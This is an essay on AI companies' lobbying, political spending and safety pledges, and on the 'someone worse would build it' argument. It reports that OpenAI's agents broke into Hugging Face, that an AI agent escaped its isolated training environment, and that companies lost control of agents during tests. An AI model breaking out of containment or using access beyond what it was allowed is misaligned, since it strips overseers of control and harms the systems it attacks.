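The networks did much better in safe seats, but backing a certain winner doesn't show that they can sway voters. White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that crypto groups give to sure winners partly to reward loyalty and raise their success rates. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, probably in part because the group also backed sure winners.

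### What did the money buy?

Issue One argues that the technology companies' lobbying in 2025 "paid off," citing Trump's order against state AI laws. The order is weak evidence of the companies' influence, because Trump had promised to deregulate AI during his campaign and his advisers wanted federal preemption of those laws for their own reasons. Better evidence would be a specific request from a company, followed by a matching change that the politician had not already planned.

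Anthropic wrote a letter asking for particular amendments to SB 1047. Within a month, Wiener made many of them and said that Anthropic's concerns had helped shape them. Anthropic gave up almost nothing for this influence. A legislator who wanted a major developer's support had good reason to listen to Anthropic, the only one offering it.

Hochul's changes to the RAISE Act are the next strongest case. After both chambers had passed the bill by wide margins, she removed the ban on dangerous releases and most of the fines, moving the text toward what the industry could accept. She also had her own reason, since matching California's law answers the complaint about conflicting state laws. The Leading the Future network had by then raised tens of millions of dollars but spent little of it, so any influence it had on her came from what it might spend later.

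It is harder to tell how much the companies influenced Newsom's veto. OpenAI, Google and Meta had asked him for it, but so had prominent Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. A year later he signed a narrower bill that avoided the industry's main objections, which fits equally well with company pressure and with the reasons he gave for the veto.

The moratorium's defeat is strong evidence that the industry can't buy whatever it wants. Minkin at Issue One found that eight large technology companies spent $36 million on federal lobbying, on AI and all other issues, in the first half of 2025. Several of them badly wanted the moratorium, but it got only one vote in the Senate.

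Companies seem to have had the most success in changing the details of a bill or getting a governor to soften it, when few voters were watching. They did worst when the issue became public and simple. The elections fit this pattern too. The fight over Bores drew attention to AI regulation, and the networks then retreated to safe seats. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

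A super PAC can still influence legislation without changing an election result. A state legislator who saw Leading the Future spend $8 million against Bores may decide not to sponsor an AI bill, and nobody would know the bill had been considered. That threat is weaker after November, but the network has more than $20 million left, enough for two more campaigns as expensive as that one.

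## Are the warnings and the calls for regulation sincere?

In the autumn of 2026, some of the companies that had lobbied against binding rules began asking for limits on AI. People explain this in three ways:

- The leaders believe what they say. They think AI could cause a catastrophe and want rules that would make one less likely.
- The warnings are hype. A product that might end the world sounds powerful enough to be worth buying or investing in.
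- The calls for rules aim at regulatory capture. Large companies can afford audits and lawyers that would ruin a start-up.

In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle gave the classic example of people supporting the same regulation for different reasons. Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the bans shut down their legal competitors. An AI executive can have both moral and commercial motives, so showing that he gains from a warning doesn't show that he is lying.

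The three explanations still predict different behavior. If the leaders are sincere, we would expect them to have warned of the danger before they had anything to sell and to say the same in private. We would also expect them to ask for rules that restrict their own companies, and sometimes to give up money or a lead over competitors for safety.

If the warnings are hype, we would expect them to be loudest around product launches and fundraising, and to fade when they start to hurt sales. We would expect them to focus more on how powerful AI is than on the company's own failures. We would also expect other companies that sell AI to give similar warnings.

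A company seeking regulatory capture would likely favor rules that it already follows and that cost large and small companies about the same amount. It would likely want a federal law that overrides state laws and protects it from lawsuits, and lose interest in any rule that would slow it down.

### What did Amodei ask for?

Amodei's requests became stricter over time. Through 2025, Anthropic mostly asked for transparency laws such as SB 53. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei asked for rules closer to those for aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, with safeguards against political favoritism. He said stricter laws passed earlier would probably have targeted the wrong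 risks, because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take.

In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he asked companies to slow down as well. Amodei gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed three steps:

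1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, especially China, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

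Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers couldn't learn much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of that time. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but he doesn't want companies to stop training models.

The second part, on November 30, outlined a federal law based on the plan. Amodei listed five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier as a whole. VandeHei and Allen report that the speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Amodei also suggested giving the government authority to block training as well as releases. No government in the comparison of existing laws has that authority directly.

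### OpenAI's shared limits

Altman agreed with the September essay within hours. In his reply, he called employee-like access for evaluators "a great idea" and promised that OpenAI would do the same (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*).

On November 30, Altman and Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want the leading companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. To pass each threshold, a company would have to show it had enough safeguards.

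They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, and a perfect predictor would score 1. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ.

Perplexity is a convenient measure because companies already calculate it, but a limit based on it could miss a lot of progress. After training a model to predict text, a company usually trains it further by rewarding it for completing tasks. This reinforcement learning can make the model much more capable without improving its predictions. Companies would also have to use the same test text, or their scores wouldn't be comparable.

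The bigger gaps in Altman and Brockman's proposal are political. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. They say only that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

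Hassabis asked for less that day, endorsing the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep AI under human control and saying he looked forward to working with governments to "get this balance right." Suleyman told Axios the same week that there was "no path forward without regulation," but a company could agree with both men without changing anything it does.

### The employees' letter

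*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that staff of frontier companies published in July 2026, now has 1,171 signatories. They argue that AI may soon automate AI research and that governments and companies may then need more time, but that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They therefore want the US government to help develop tools for pacing AI progress.

The signatories asked for the ability to slow down later, but many people took this for a stronger demand. ABC7 Los Angeles, for example, headlined its report *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Some signatories did want more. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate without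 waiting for the government.

### Which requests would bind the company making them?

| Request | Who made it | Would it bind them? |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Amodei; Altman promised the same | Anthropic has started, but no law requires it to continue |
| Common limits among companies in democracies | Amodei | Only if rivals agree, and perhaps only with government help |
| Coordination with China | Amodei | Only after governments reach an agreement |
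| Legal duties to assess risks and accept audits | Amodei | Yes, if Congress acts, though Anthropic already does much of this |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a model helps build the next | Amodei | Yes, if Congress acts; Anthropic has adopted 14 days by itself |
| Government power to block training | Amodei | Yes, if Congress acts |
| Shared limits on superintelligence | Altman and Brockman | Only after companies agree on the limits |
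| A global pact on human control | Hassabis | Not yet, because it contains no specific duty |
| Tools for pacing | Employees, including Amodei | No |

Amodei's request for government power to block training and the 60-to-90-day wait are the hardest proposals to explain as self-serving, much harder than the audits. Both would restrict Anthropic's most valuable work. After June's export-control order, Anthropic also has reason to know that a hostile administration could use the power to block training against it.

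But the proposed laws place no burden on companies until Congress passes them. With Trump opposed, leaders could ask for strict rules, confident that they wouldn't have to obey them. What leaders said and did when they could lose something by it is therefore better evidence of their sincerity.

### Warnings from before there was anything to sell

Most of the leaders who warn of catastrophe began doing so long before they had a product. In October 2014 Musk compared AI to "summoning the demon." In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." Hassabis and his co-founders reportedly made an ethics board a condition of selling DeepMind to Google in 2014. Amodei was working on AI safety by 2016, five years before he helped start Anthropic.

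This seriously weakens the claim that the leaders made up the danger to sell chatbots. A more careful version of that claim is less affected, because a founder needs money and talented staff before he needs customers, and fear of what Google might do with AI helped OpenAI attract both. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) notes that such concerns led to the company's founding, and that its founders thought a nonprofit would be more trustworthy than Google.

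But OpenAI's founders also argued about the danger in private. In emails that came out in Musk's lawsuit, Ilya Sutskever objected that Musk could gain absolute control over AGI. Musk was helping to fund OpenAI at the time, so Sutskever is unlikely to have said this to raise money.

The heads of other technology companies also have AI to sell, but they have mostly played the danger down, which suggests that talk of extinction is not an easy way to increase sales. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about AGI arriving. Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, has profited more from the AI boom than almost any other, said the same year that he had never worried about the technology. In 2016, Zuckerberg called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid.

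Warnings might still help a company that presents itself as the careful one sell its products. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a global mechanism to slow or pause AI. Scientific American quoted the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa as saying, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down." He thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* agreed with the warning but said the company had understated the risks and how hard it would be to control them. Because the Council doesn't sell AI, its agreement shows that a person can reach Amodei's conclusion without his financial interest in it, though it can't show what he privately believes.

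### Did the warnings soften as the companies grew?

The warnings softened for a while, most clearly at OpenAI. Late in 2023, Altman told an interviewer that he didn't expect AI to wipe everyone out. His September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* didn't mention extinction, and the only danger he specified was disruption to jobs. OpenAI also removed "safely" from the mission statement on its tax form for 2024. Fortune (2026) reports that Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability, noticed the change and found it ominous.

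Amodei changed his emphasis too. In October 2024, partly because he had a reputation for predicting doom, he published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay on how much good AI could do. He didn't withdraw his warnings, though.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked less about extinction in 2023 and 2024, even as the company raised ever larger sums. If his warnings had been hype to attract investors, he should have talked about it more. Sincerity alone doesn't easily explain the change either. He may have become less worried once he saw that ChatGPT mostly did what people asked, but he also had more investors, lawyers and regulators to please, and Washington was turning against regulation. He probably felt free to say more or less about the danger depending on his audience.

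AI company leaders had new evidence when they renewed their warnings in 2026. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, and AI research was speeding up. Anthropic also had shares to sell, because it was about to go public. But Altman gave warnings too, even though OpenAI had postponed its own offering.

The companies' statements about their own failures may be more revealing. Warning about a future superintelligence can make a company look powerful, but admitting that it lost control of its own agents makes it look careless. California alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only about a third of the cases in which it lost control of agents during tests. If the state proves this, it would fit the hype explanation well, because OpenAI would have been much more open about the danger in general than about its own part in it. Amodei wrote in September that similar but less severe incidents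 had happened at Anthropic, an admission that does little to promote the company.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to a different claim of Amodei's, that the right choices can make the risk very small. He finds it too convenient and complains that Amodei asserts it more than he argues for it. Anthropic's strategy depends on this claim being true. A reader who suspects money has influenced Amodei's views should be at least as suspicious of this reassurance as of the warnings, since a chief executive has much more to gain from believing his company can build the technology safely.

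### How much did Anthropic's delay cost?

In the November essay, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company would extend the delay if necessary.

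Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that make its models more capable to areas such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Karpf has seen the company advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. At that rate, 100 people cost $40 million a year, an amount Anthropic took in about every five hours in the third quarter. Losing their work on capabilities matters more than the money, because very few people can do it.

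Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would use up nearly half its lead. But that assumes the company lost six weeks of progress, and outsiders can't tell whether it did. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another noticed that the delay would end about when the new Congress took office.

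Anthropic would be taking a large risk if it had invented the delay. Hundreds of employees would know, and any of them could tell a reporter. The company now has public shareholders, who can sue if it misleads them about something important. It could remove most of the doubt by letting its embedded evaluators publish how it used its computing power during those weeks.

Anthropic's share price is a poor guide to what the delay cost. Suppose all of the company's future profits arrived six weeks late, and investors value money a year from now at 10% less than money today. The company would be worth about 1.2% less, or roughly $19 billion at a value of $1.6 trillion. A newly listed stock can easily move by more than that in a day, and Anthropic's rose 17% on its first. The company also called for strict new laws and announced a discovery about encryption on the day of the essay, so even a sharp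 fall wouldn't show which news had worried investors. A rival overtaking Anthropic in the spring and taking its customers would be a clearer sign of the delay's cost.

The delay also has to be weighed against Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Seven months later, Amodei was asking the whole industry to slow down. The company then chose a delay that no rule required, which counts in its favor, but it kept the freedom to decide when to delay and for how long. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite near-term disadvantages and sometimes doesn't, and that it sometimes had little choice.

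### Why 14 days and not 60?

Anthropic has also adopted an experimental 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model in research to make future models more capable. Amodei calls this a small first step toward a speed limit.

It is small. If a company trained three such models a year, Anthropic's rule would keep its newest model out of that research for 42 days a year. The law Amodei proposes would keep it out for 180 to 270 days. Work could continue with older models, so the law wouldn't delay progress by that many days, but it would slow progress far more than the voluntary rule does.

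Amodei asks Congress to require a 60-day delay but gives 14 days himself, and this gap doesn't show whether he is sincere. He might ask for 60 days because he knows Congress won't require them, and give 14 because they are a small sacrifice. But a sincere leader in a race would also accept a longer delay if his rivals had to accept it too, as the two-firm example showed. If Congress came close to passing the longer delay and Anthropic then lobbied to shorten it, that would suggest insincerity.

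### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its own work twice. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, Axios reported. In late September it paused training and evaluation for 11 days, which Altman and Brockman say came "at a real competitive cost."

OpenAI's September pause was broader than Anthropic's delay, which affected only one stage of work on one model. The pause was also much shorter, and it came after an AI agent escaped from the isolated environment in which OpenAI was training it. Most companies would stop to find out how that had happened, if only because a second escape could bring lawsuits or new laws. The pause shows that OpenAI will interrupt its work for safety when something has just gone wrong. Anthropic's delay is somewhat stronger evidence of concern because, according to Amodei, nothing had gone wrong beforehand.

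Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI don't appear to have announced a comparable delay for safety reasons. Neither Hassabis nor Musk has publicly given up much for safety in 2026, which makes it harder to judge whether they mean what they say. Hassabis may have held models back without announcing it.

### The staff who want to stop

Employees have less reason than a chief executive to feign concern to lawmakers. *AI: The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) summarizes an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their most capable internal models. Some would keep future models for internal use, while others question whether to train new ones at all. Amodei confirmed part of this when he wrote that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule.

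Researchers have been pressing for more influence over safety decisions, and some have joined public campaigns, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026).

The employees' fears are hard to explain as marketing. A company can't sell a model it can't release, and employees who complain to reporters risk damaging their employer. Many employees own shares that would rise if the public came to see their company's AI as enormously powerful, but the shares would rise more if the AI were also safe to sell. The employees could still be wrong about the danger. Their concern also doesn't prove that company leaders share it, since some employees spoke up because they thought their leaders weren't worried enough.

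### The capture charge from the right

David Sacks, the venture capitalist who co-chairs Trump's council on science and technology, makes two arguments against the calls for regulation. One is that the companies could slow down on their own. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that he challenged them on September 14 to do so, saying they don't need Washington's permission. He has a point, as Anthropic's delay later showed. But a company that slows down alone gives up its position and may reduce the risk only a little. That explains why a leader would want a law, but it doesn't excuse him from doing what he can in the meantime.

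Sacks's other argument is regulatory capture. When Amodei proposed his five principles, Sacks called the duties "fixed costs that big labs can absorb." In a hypothetical case where audits and evaluators cost $20 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.03% of its revenue on them, while a start-up with $40 million in revenue would spend half of its revenue.

Much depends on which companies the law would cover. Sacks objects to a threshold of 10^25 operations, which he says is about 100 times below what the leading models need, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. As computing gets cheaper, more start-ups would cross it. In October he wrote that some ideas in a bill drafted by Anthropic, which has the same threshold, "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies," according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety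 Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

That concession leaves room for a compromise. The EU presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose a systemic risk, so developers that sell them in Europe already have similar duties. Congress could still spare small companies by copying California, which applies its strictest duties only to developers with revenue above $500 million. But a small company can also build a dangerous model, especially as better methods get more out of the same amount of computing. Safety advocates worry most about models that anyone can download and modify. If Anthropic refused a revenue threshold without a good reason, the charge of regulatory capture would look much stronger.

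Sacks can oppose the leaders without thinking they are lying. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said that fear of AI was "becoming a panic," and people in a panic are usually sincere. He also has his own interests, since venture capitalists make their money from the start-ups he wants to protect.

### The capture charge from the left

Dave Karpf, who wants much more regulation than Sacks does, also thinks Amodei's plan serves Anthropic. He believes Amodei means what he says, though he doesn't extend this to Altman or Musk. But he argues Amodei's concern comes second to his business: "He is not worried enough to delay going public." Karpf wants the government to design the rules and calls it a mistake to let the industry shape them, even if its leaders mean well.

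Karpf's best example is the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors have power because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator who works inside Anthropic but earns a fraction of what its employees earn may soon apply for a job there. Karpf thinks the arrangement would resemble the one between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved its misleading accounts.

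Outside evaluators are sometimes willing to criticize AI companies. METR, the group Amodei named as a possible evaluator, published an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in that was unflattering to OpenAI. But a company that can withdraw an evaluator's access at any time has leverage over what the evaluator publishes, and only a law would remove that leverage.

Other critics share Karpf's worry. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the two companies appeared to be seeking public favor and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules (PBS News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026).

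The November essay answers some of this criticism. Karpf had written that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself, but Amodei now says that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." Mowshowitz also quotes him taking two positions that a company seeking regulatory capture would be expected to oppose. Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and he says that obeying the law should not protect a company from lawsuits when it fails to take reasonable care.

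The timing of Anthropic's change of position still favors Karpf. In 2024, the company asked California to drop detailed safety rules that the state would have enforced before any harm occurred. In 2026, with many times the revenue, it is asking Congress for rules of that kind. Amodei says the dangers are now clear enough to write good rules, and he can point to the summer's events. But a company that wanted to keep out smaller rivals would have changed its position at about the same time.

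### Can a company ask for limits while its president funds the other side?

Greg Brockman signed the memo that asks for limits on superintelligence. He and his wife are among the largest donors to Leading the Future, the super PAC network that campaigns for light regulation and opposed the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act.

A charitable reading is that someone can support the network's stated goal of one national standard in place of many state laws while still wanting strict limits on the most powerful systems. Brockman may also have changed his mind. The network was already well funded by the end of 2025, months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

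But even the stronger version of the RAISE Act that its sponsor wanted was milder than a cap on how intelligent AI may become. It's hard to see how the network's kind of politics would lead to the limits in the memo. The memo also requires nothing of OpenAI until other companies agree to it, while the donations could make a binding rule less likely right away. A lawmaker trying to guess what Brockman wants would be sensible to give the donations more weight than the memo.

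The politics of a company's investors are weaker evidence of its sincerity. Andreessen Horowitz holds shares in OpenAI and helped pay for the network, but OpenAI can't control how the firm spends its money. Similarly, Google and Amazon together own more than a quarter of Anthropic, and both pressed the Senate to keep the ten-year ban on state AI laws that Amodei opposed in public. Nobody takes their lobbying as evidence that Amodei secretly wanted the ban.

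Brockman, by contrast, helps run OpenAI and signed the memo on its behalf. He could ask the network to spend its remaining money on candidates who would put the memo's limits into law.

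## Is "someone worse would build it" a good reason to go on?

A leader who sincerely fears AI may keep building it because he thinks a less careful company would take his place. People often use this replaceability argument to say only that stopping would not reduce the risk. In its strongest form, it says that taking part makes everyone safer:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI whether or not our company exists.
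2. We are more careful than whoever would otherwise lead.
3. From the frontier, we can improve how other companies behave.
4. The total risk is therefore lower if we take part.

If the first three claims are true, a person who fears AI has a good reason to start an AI company, and the more he fears it, the better the reason.

### Three companies that began this way

On May 25, 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first." The email, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, came out through Musk's lawsuit. In the longer excerpt in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Altman also proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit,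 while its staff earned pay like a start-up's.

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. In 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship," according to Tom's Hardware. Fortune (2023) reported that Musk had hoped OpenAI would be a counterweight to Google. The "someone worse" in 2015 was therefore DeepMind, although Hassabis worried about AI too.

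Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020, partly over how it handled safety, and founded Anthropic. Coxon says Anthropic's staff carry on because they trust nobody else to act responsibly, which is the replaceability argument.

Musk launched xAI in 2023 to compete with OpenAI. Hagy (2023) wrote that Musk and Altman agreed AI could wipe out humanity, and that this was why they were racing each other to build a superintelligence aligned with human interests. Two years later, Musk gave a simpler explanation, quoted on If Anyone Builds It. He said one could be a spectator or a participant, and "I'd rather be a participant." He was assuming that superintelligence would be built anyway, but he didn't claim that others would build it less safely. That claim would have been hard to defend, because in July 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler, and days later the company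 released a new model without publishing its safety tests.

Each new company joined the race without removing a competitor. Musk has come close to admitting this. In The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026), he says that founding OpenAI, and Anthropic's later split from it, sped up the race he had hoped to slow. He has reason to criticize both companies because he competes with them, but this criticism also applies to him.

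A company that builds AI only to keep someone worse from winning should be willing to stop competing with someone better and help them. OpenAI promised to do this in its 2018 charter if a safety-conscious project with good values came close to building AGI first. It has never publicly done so, and no frontier company has stepped aside for a rival it considered more careful.

### Amodei's race to the top

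Anthropic has developed the third claim furthest. Amodei calls its strategy a "Race to the Top" and describes several ways for one company's good conduct to spread:

- Anthropic publishes its safety methods, and other companies adopt them.
- Talented people prefer a responsible employer, so rivals copy its practices to compete for staff. Customers and the press can have a similar effect.
- Anthropic publishes detailed analyses of the risks, which help the public and governments oversee the whole industry.

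Amodei says that when recruits join his company because of one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, because frontier companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. But he doesn't name any of the practices or companies, so outsiders can't check how often this works.

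He also says the phrase doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he admits "a real tension" because the strategy works better for the company in the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field." He thinks Anthropic has made many mistakes in managing this tension, but that its record supports the strategy overall.

Amodei adds in a footnote that a company that isn't in the lead can still push others to improve, though less powerfully. If a company in second place kept most of its influence and sped up AI development much less, a careful company should prefer to be second. Amodei doesn't estimate either effect, and Anthropic now competes for first place.

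The argument also works only if, without the company, others would build equally capable AI almost as soon but would not develop or adopt the same safety practices. Both could be true, since customers pay for capability, while much safety work benefits everyone and not just the company that does it. But a company influential enough to change its rivals' safety practices can probably also change how fast they build.

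### What spread, and what sped up

Safety frameworks are the best example of a practice that spread. OpenAI published one three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish their own. California and New York later wrote the practice into law, which was easier because companies had shown that it was workable.

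Anthropic doesn't deserve all the credit, because METR had promoted the idea and the British government had asked companies to publish safety policies before its summit in November 2023. Weaker promises may spread the same way, since OpenAI added its clause on careless rivals six months after Anthropic loosened its own.

A safety method can also make AI more profitable. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, showed how to train an AI system by having people choose the better of two behaviors. They wanted AI to do what people intended. The same method later made ChatGPT pleasant and useful enough to attract a hundred million users, which intensified the race.

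The timing of ChatGPT's release is an especially difficult case for the race to the top. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. The Atlantic later reported that OpenAI's leaders heard rumors that Anthropic was building a chatbot and told their staff to launch one within weeks, and ChatGPT came out that November. Anthropic may therefore have sped up a rival merely by having a model. OpenAI was already preparing GPT-4 and would probably have released a chatbot before long, so the rumor may have moved the launch forward by only a few months.

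Foreign newcomers can have the same effect. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Altman welcomed the competition and said OpenAI would "pull up some releases."

### When does a careful newcomer lower the risk?

A newcomer's greater care may or may not outweigh the safety work lost because its entry speeds up the race. As an invented example, suppose the leading AI system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if the newcomer stays out. If the newcomer enters and takes the lead, its care halves that danger. But each year of safety work lost to the faster race adds four percentage points to the danger before the halving.

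The total risk then depends on how much time is lost and how likely the newcomer is to lead:

| Safety work lost | Newcomer certain to lead | 50% likely to lead | 25% likely to lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 15% | 17.5% |
| 1 year | 12% | 18% | 21% |
| 2 years | 14% | 21% | 24.5% |
| 5 years | 20% | 30% | 35% |

A newcomer that is certain to lead lowers the risk unless it makes the world lose five years or more. With a 50% chance of leading, it lowers the risk only if the world loses at most 20 months, and with a 25% chance, less than nine months. A founder who overestimates his chance of winning will therefore also overestimate how much good his company does.

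The race to the top can change the result. Suppose the newcomer has even odds of leading and its entry shortens the timeline by two years, which raises the risk to 21%. If the newcomer's example also leads the rival to reduce the danger it poses by a quarter, the total risk falls to 17.5%, which makes the newcomer worth having.

All these figures assume that only the leader's system can cause a catastrophe. If the rival deploys its system too, the newcomer has added a second source of danger. With no time lost and independent failures, the chance that at least one system causes a catastrophe is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8), or 28%. Amodei expects carefully built AI to be among the best defenses against careless AI. In this example, it would have to prevent nearly half of the catastrophes the rival's system would otherwise cause to bring the risk back to 20%.

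There is also good reason to think lost time matters. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) accept for the sake of argument that safety researchers need advanced models to study and to use as assistants. But if development goes twice as fast, researchers have each generation of models for only half as long before a more dangerous one replaces it. Laws and agreements also take time, and better AI can speed them up only so much.

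Nobody knows how much benefit or harm Anthropic's entry has caused. Its influence on safety frameworks is easier to see than its effect on how soon superintelligence arrives, so the benefit is more readily recognized than the harm.

### Does "anyway" mean "just as soon"?

In his email, Altman went from claiming that nobody can stop AI to suggesting building it first. But even if AI is inevitable, people could still delay it, and a few more years might be enough to learn how to control it. Karpf also rejects the claim that AI is inevitable, arguing that regulation and commercial incentives shape which technologies people build and how.

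Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, argued for slowing down AI in a December 2022 essay. She listed valuable technologies that people have delayed or given up, often for decades. American regulators kept researchers from testing strep A vaccines on people from the 1970s until the 2000s. Biologists paused some genetic engineering experiments in the 1970s while they worked out safety rules, and nobody is known to have cloned a human.

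Her examples show that people can restrain a technology without a world government, but not that they could restrain AI, which promises far more money and military power than cloning. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then secretly built an enormous program to make them. Still, anyone who says slowing AI is impossible needs a better reason than that technology always advances.

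In TIME in 2023, Grace compared AI development to a crowd crossing thin ice to reach riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully. But one person decides to sprint because he thinks he would do it more carefully than Bob, who might otherwise sprint first. Even if he is right about Bob, his own sprint could break the ice.

### "It makes no difference whether or not I do it"

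The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the general form of this excuse in his 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It." One of his examples is a scientist who thinks his country shouldn't develop chemical weapons but takes a job developing them because someone else would do it if he refused.

Glover takes this defense seriously, since he judges actions by their consequences. He replies that the scientist has probably left some consequences out:

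- The scientist could do something useful instead, while the person who replaces him might not have chosen useful work anyway.
- Colleagues who respect him may find the work more acceptable if he takes it. If he refuses on principle, he may make it slightly less so.
- He can campaign against such research more convincingly if he isn't doing it.
- Doing work he disapproves of for complicated reasons may damage his honesty and self-respect.

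These points apply more strongly to the head of a frontier company than to an unknown chemist. Glover says that a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal. If Amodei or Altman closed his company because he thought the work was too dangerous, it would be news around the world, and lawmakers might act. But a company head who stays in the industry has access to governments and frontier models that he might lose by leaving.

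Glover also describes "spirals," in which each person's choice makes others more likely to make the same choice. When people sell a currency, for example, confidence in it falls and more people sell. The founding of AI companies looks like such a spiral. Fear of Google helped produce OpenAI, distrust of OpenAI helped produce Anthropic, and Musk then started xAI. A founder who counts only the risk from his own models leaves out the risk from companies that his company provokes others to start.

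Glover doesn't think such effects are always decisive. His scientist might be right to accept the job if he had a large family to support, little influence and no other work to go to. Glover is also wary of people who refuse only to keep their own hands clean while others suffer as a result. So he would not reject Amodei's argument outright, but he would want Amodei to consider all the consequences of building.

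*Making No Difference* (2021), a set of Pomona College course notes on Glover's essay, raises the worry that people who accepted arguments like "someone worse would build it" would use bad versions of them to excuse terrible behavior. A founder with billions of dollars at stake is badly placed to judge whether his own version is good.

### What if the someone else is China?

American companies could slow down together under an American law, but that law wouldn't bind China. Amodei writes that not building AI could simply place it in the hands of authoritarian powers. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told TheWrap that China won't stop because the United States does, and that a Chinese lead wouldn't remove the underlying dangers.

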